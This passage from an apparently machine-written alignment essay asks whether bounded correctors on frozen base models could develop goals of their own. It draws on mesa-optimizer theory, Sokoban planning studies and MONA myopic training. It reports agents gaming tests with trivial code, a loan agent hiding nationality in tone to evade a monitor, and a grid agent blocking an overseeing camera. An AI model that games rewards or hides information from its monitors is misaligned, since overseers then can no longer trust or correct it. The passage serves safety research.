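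A later study of the same network found something closer to search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plan. Some of the channels in its memory each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move that way. The plan develops as follows:

1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
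2. With each round of computation, it extends these fragments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a fragment and erase it.
4. If two routes for the same box compete, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

Cutting the connections responsible for the suppression left both routes active. Erasing the stored values in the channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

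The 2025 paper concludes that learned optimizers acting in an environment exist, and that the one it studied has an objective slightly different from its training reward. Training penalized each step by 0.1, but the values along a route do not encode its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes, though the mismatch does no harm in Sokoban.

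Whether this process counts as searching for a high score depends partly on the definition, since the network compares fragments of routes rather than finished plans with predicted scores. Still, a million weights seem to be enough for planning, at least under favourable conditions. The network had memory, a view of the whole level and 900,000 different levels to train on, and most of the benefit of extra thinking time took 70 million training steps to appear. The learned correction that pushed a slippery block was trained for only a million steps on one task.

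### What the training rewards

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why varied tasks favour learned optimizers. Suppose that training can do a total amount $P$ of optimization and has to prepare a network for $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own behaviour. Building a network that does an amount $x$ of optimization by itself in each situation uses up $f(x)$. Training spreads the rest over all the situations, so each one gets

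$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For example, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $10x$, so $x$ can be at most 100. With five kinds of situation, pure habit gives each kind 200 units and pure search gives each 100. With 20 kinds, pure habit gives each 50, while pure search still gives 100. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions are questionable, but the model suggests that a corrector for stacking one kind of cube would gain little from search. A corrector for a general-purpose language model has to handle far more kinds of situation.

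The training signal also matters. The table lists five kinds of corrector, roughly in order of how much their training rewards planning ahead.

| Corrector | Example | When planning ahead would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | A steering vector | Never, because the vector computes nothing |
| Supervised rewriter | Aligner | When imitating the examples requires it |
| Local error rule | The fault-recovery controller for walking robots | Never, because only the current error changes the weights |
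| One-step reward | A rewriter scored on each answer separately | Only within that step |
| Long-run return | Policy Decorator | Whenever a correction now raises a later reward |

The order is only approximate in the middle, because a local error rule is more short-sighted than a supervised rewriter but keeps changing the corrector's weights after deployment, when people are less likely to check them. The table also leaves out any abilities the corrector had before it was trained to correct. Aligner's corrector is a language model with billions of weights, so it may already be able to plan. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people may encourage learned optimization, because people pursue goals, and a network that can reason about this could reuse the same machinery for its own optimization. This could apply to a rewriter that learns from human revisions, since its training to some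 extent rewards predicting people.

When a corrector is trained to raise long-run return, the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward 50 steps away counts for 61% of its value if γ is 0.99, and for 0.5% if γ is 0.9. In a residual policy, the frozen base policy is part of the corrector's environment, so training on long-run return creates an incentive for the corrector to learn how the base policy responds to each correction.

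Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a formal argument for separating short horizons from long ones. They consider an agent that accepts a goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of achieving it is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, their procedure recovers the probability $P$ that an action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

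$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P$ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 with 101. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore contain an accurate model of its surroundings. If an agent is optimal only for the state immediately after its action, its choices need not reveal anything useful about these probabilities. The proof assumes the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

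These theorems only partly support the ranking. A model of the world is not a goal. The proofs also concern agents that can pursue many different goals on request, whereas most correctors learn a single task. The theorems do suggest that a corrector that performs many tasks well over the long run would have the knowledge it needs to plan.

Memory makes planning easier because it lets a network continue a computation from one step to the next, as the Sokoban network does. A corrector without memory can still store information in its surroundings if its output affects its later inputs. For example, a robot's position reflects the corrector's earlier pushes, and a corrector that rewrites text sentence by sentence reads the text it has already corrected. Whether training rewards the corrector for using this information depends on whether the training objective counts later rewards.

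### Short-sighted training and its cost

A designer can stop later rewards from counting. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an approval score. An overseer sets the approval score by predicting how useful the action will be later, without observing what actually follows. This is a form of *myopic training*, in which each action earns credit only for its own step.

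Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, gains nothing by influencing later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

The MONA paper tests the idea in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

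Another experiment shows how an agent can use its own output as memory. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It avoided penalties and made more accurate decisions than the permitted information allowed. The MONA agent's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

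The remaining test used a small grid where a camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling into a hole. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, but the MONA agent didn't.

In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with the actual result of letting a frozen model finish the task. The agent still received credit for only one step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to take nationality into account. If a designer scores each correction by letting the frozen base model continue, the base model's later behaviour likewise becomes part of the one-step reward, so the corrector is not short-sighted.

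Myopic training also reduces performance. In cube stacking, the only reward comes from success, so nearly every step earns nothing and a myopic corrector has almost nothing to learn from. An overseer would have to give each correction an approval score, in episodes of up to 200 steps. If that score is perfect, myopic training finds the best policy. If it is the long-run reward an expert would expect to earn after the action, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. But an overseer cannot approve of a good action whose value nobody recognises. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for systems then in use, because reward hacking was still fairly easy to detect and fix.

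A designer can compromise by counting rewards a few steps ahead. In the grid, this made up for inaccurate approval scores, but beyond a certain horizon the agent began to block the camera. A shorter horizon is not guaranteed to be safer, because a short-sighted agent can still set up an exploit by accident. Myopic training also only stops rewarding plans whose benefits come later, and does not remove goals that a model already had.

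### The case that limited correctors will not develop goals

A capable base model may make the corrector less likely to acquire a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training is less likely to produce a search procedure if programmers have already built one into the system. A base model that already plans the arm's movement may have the same effect, because the corrector can then get most of the available reward by fixing small errors as they appear.

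Training may also have trouble finding a search procedure even where one would help. It improves a network in small steps, and a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before any of it raises the score. Correctors for robots also have to respond quickly, which favours stored habits over lengthy computation. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that if an optimizer does emerge under such time pressure, it is more likely to pursue a simple stand-in for the training objective, because working out the real one takes longer.

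A tight bound on the corrector's output also reduces what it could achieve by planning. In Policy Decorator, only a few critical states needed adjustment, and a slight correction in those states was enough. A network can learn to recognise such states without predicting far ahead.

### What an output bound leaves open

Bounding the corrector's output limits how far it can act on a goal without restricting which goal it has. The tanh function limits only the network's final outputs, so the earlier layers can still compute anything their size allows. Training keeps any computation that increases reward within the bound, including planning.

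A tight bound might even encourage planning. If each correction can add at most 0.03, shifting a gripper by the equivalent of 1.5 full-strength movements takes at least 50 corrections in the same direction. A corrector that starts 50 steps early therefore gets more reward than one that reacts too late to cover the distance. This argument applies only if the task needs such a large shift and the corrector's training counts rewards that far ahead. It is stronger if a small, well-timed correction can cause a large change in the base model's behavior.

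The optimistic case seems stronger for a memoryless corrector that learns one narrow task from immediate rewards. It is much weaker for a corrector that has memory, learns from long-run return over many tasks, and works on top of a capable base model. Such a corrector would have the means to plan and would be rewarded for doing so, and the Sokoban results suggest that its small size would not prevent it from planning.

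### Missing experiments

Nobody appears to have looked for a goal inside a bounded corrector. The Sokoban studies examined a complete policy, with no frozen model. Tcheng and Zhu did train adapters on a frozen model, but the adapters were too small to hold a plan. Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon and measured their agents' behavior, but did not examine how the agents represented the future.

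To test this directly, researchers could train similar correctors on the same frozen policy, varying the horizon, the correction bound and whether the corrector has memory. They could then probe whether each corrector's activations predict its own later corrections or the base policy's later actions, and whether editing those activations changes those corrections or actions. If tight bounds encourage planning, the activations should predict further ahead as the bound shrinks, at least until the corrector has too little authority for a plan to be useful.

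Replacing the base policy after training could help show whether the corrector has learned habits or a goal. Suppose the new policy makes different errors and the corrector can see its proposed actions. A corrector with fixed habits would mostly repeat its old corrections, while one optimizing for a goal would find new corrections that lead to the same outcome. The test would also need a situation where the intended outcome differs from others that earned the same reward in training, such as one where the doors turn blue and other objects are red. Otherwise, a corrector with the wrong goal would behave just like one with the right goal.
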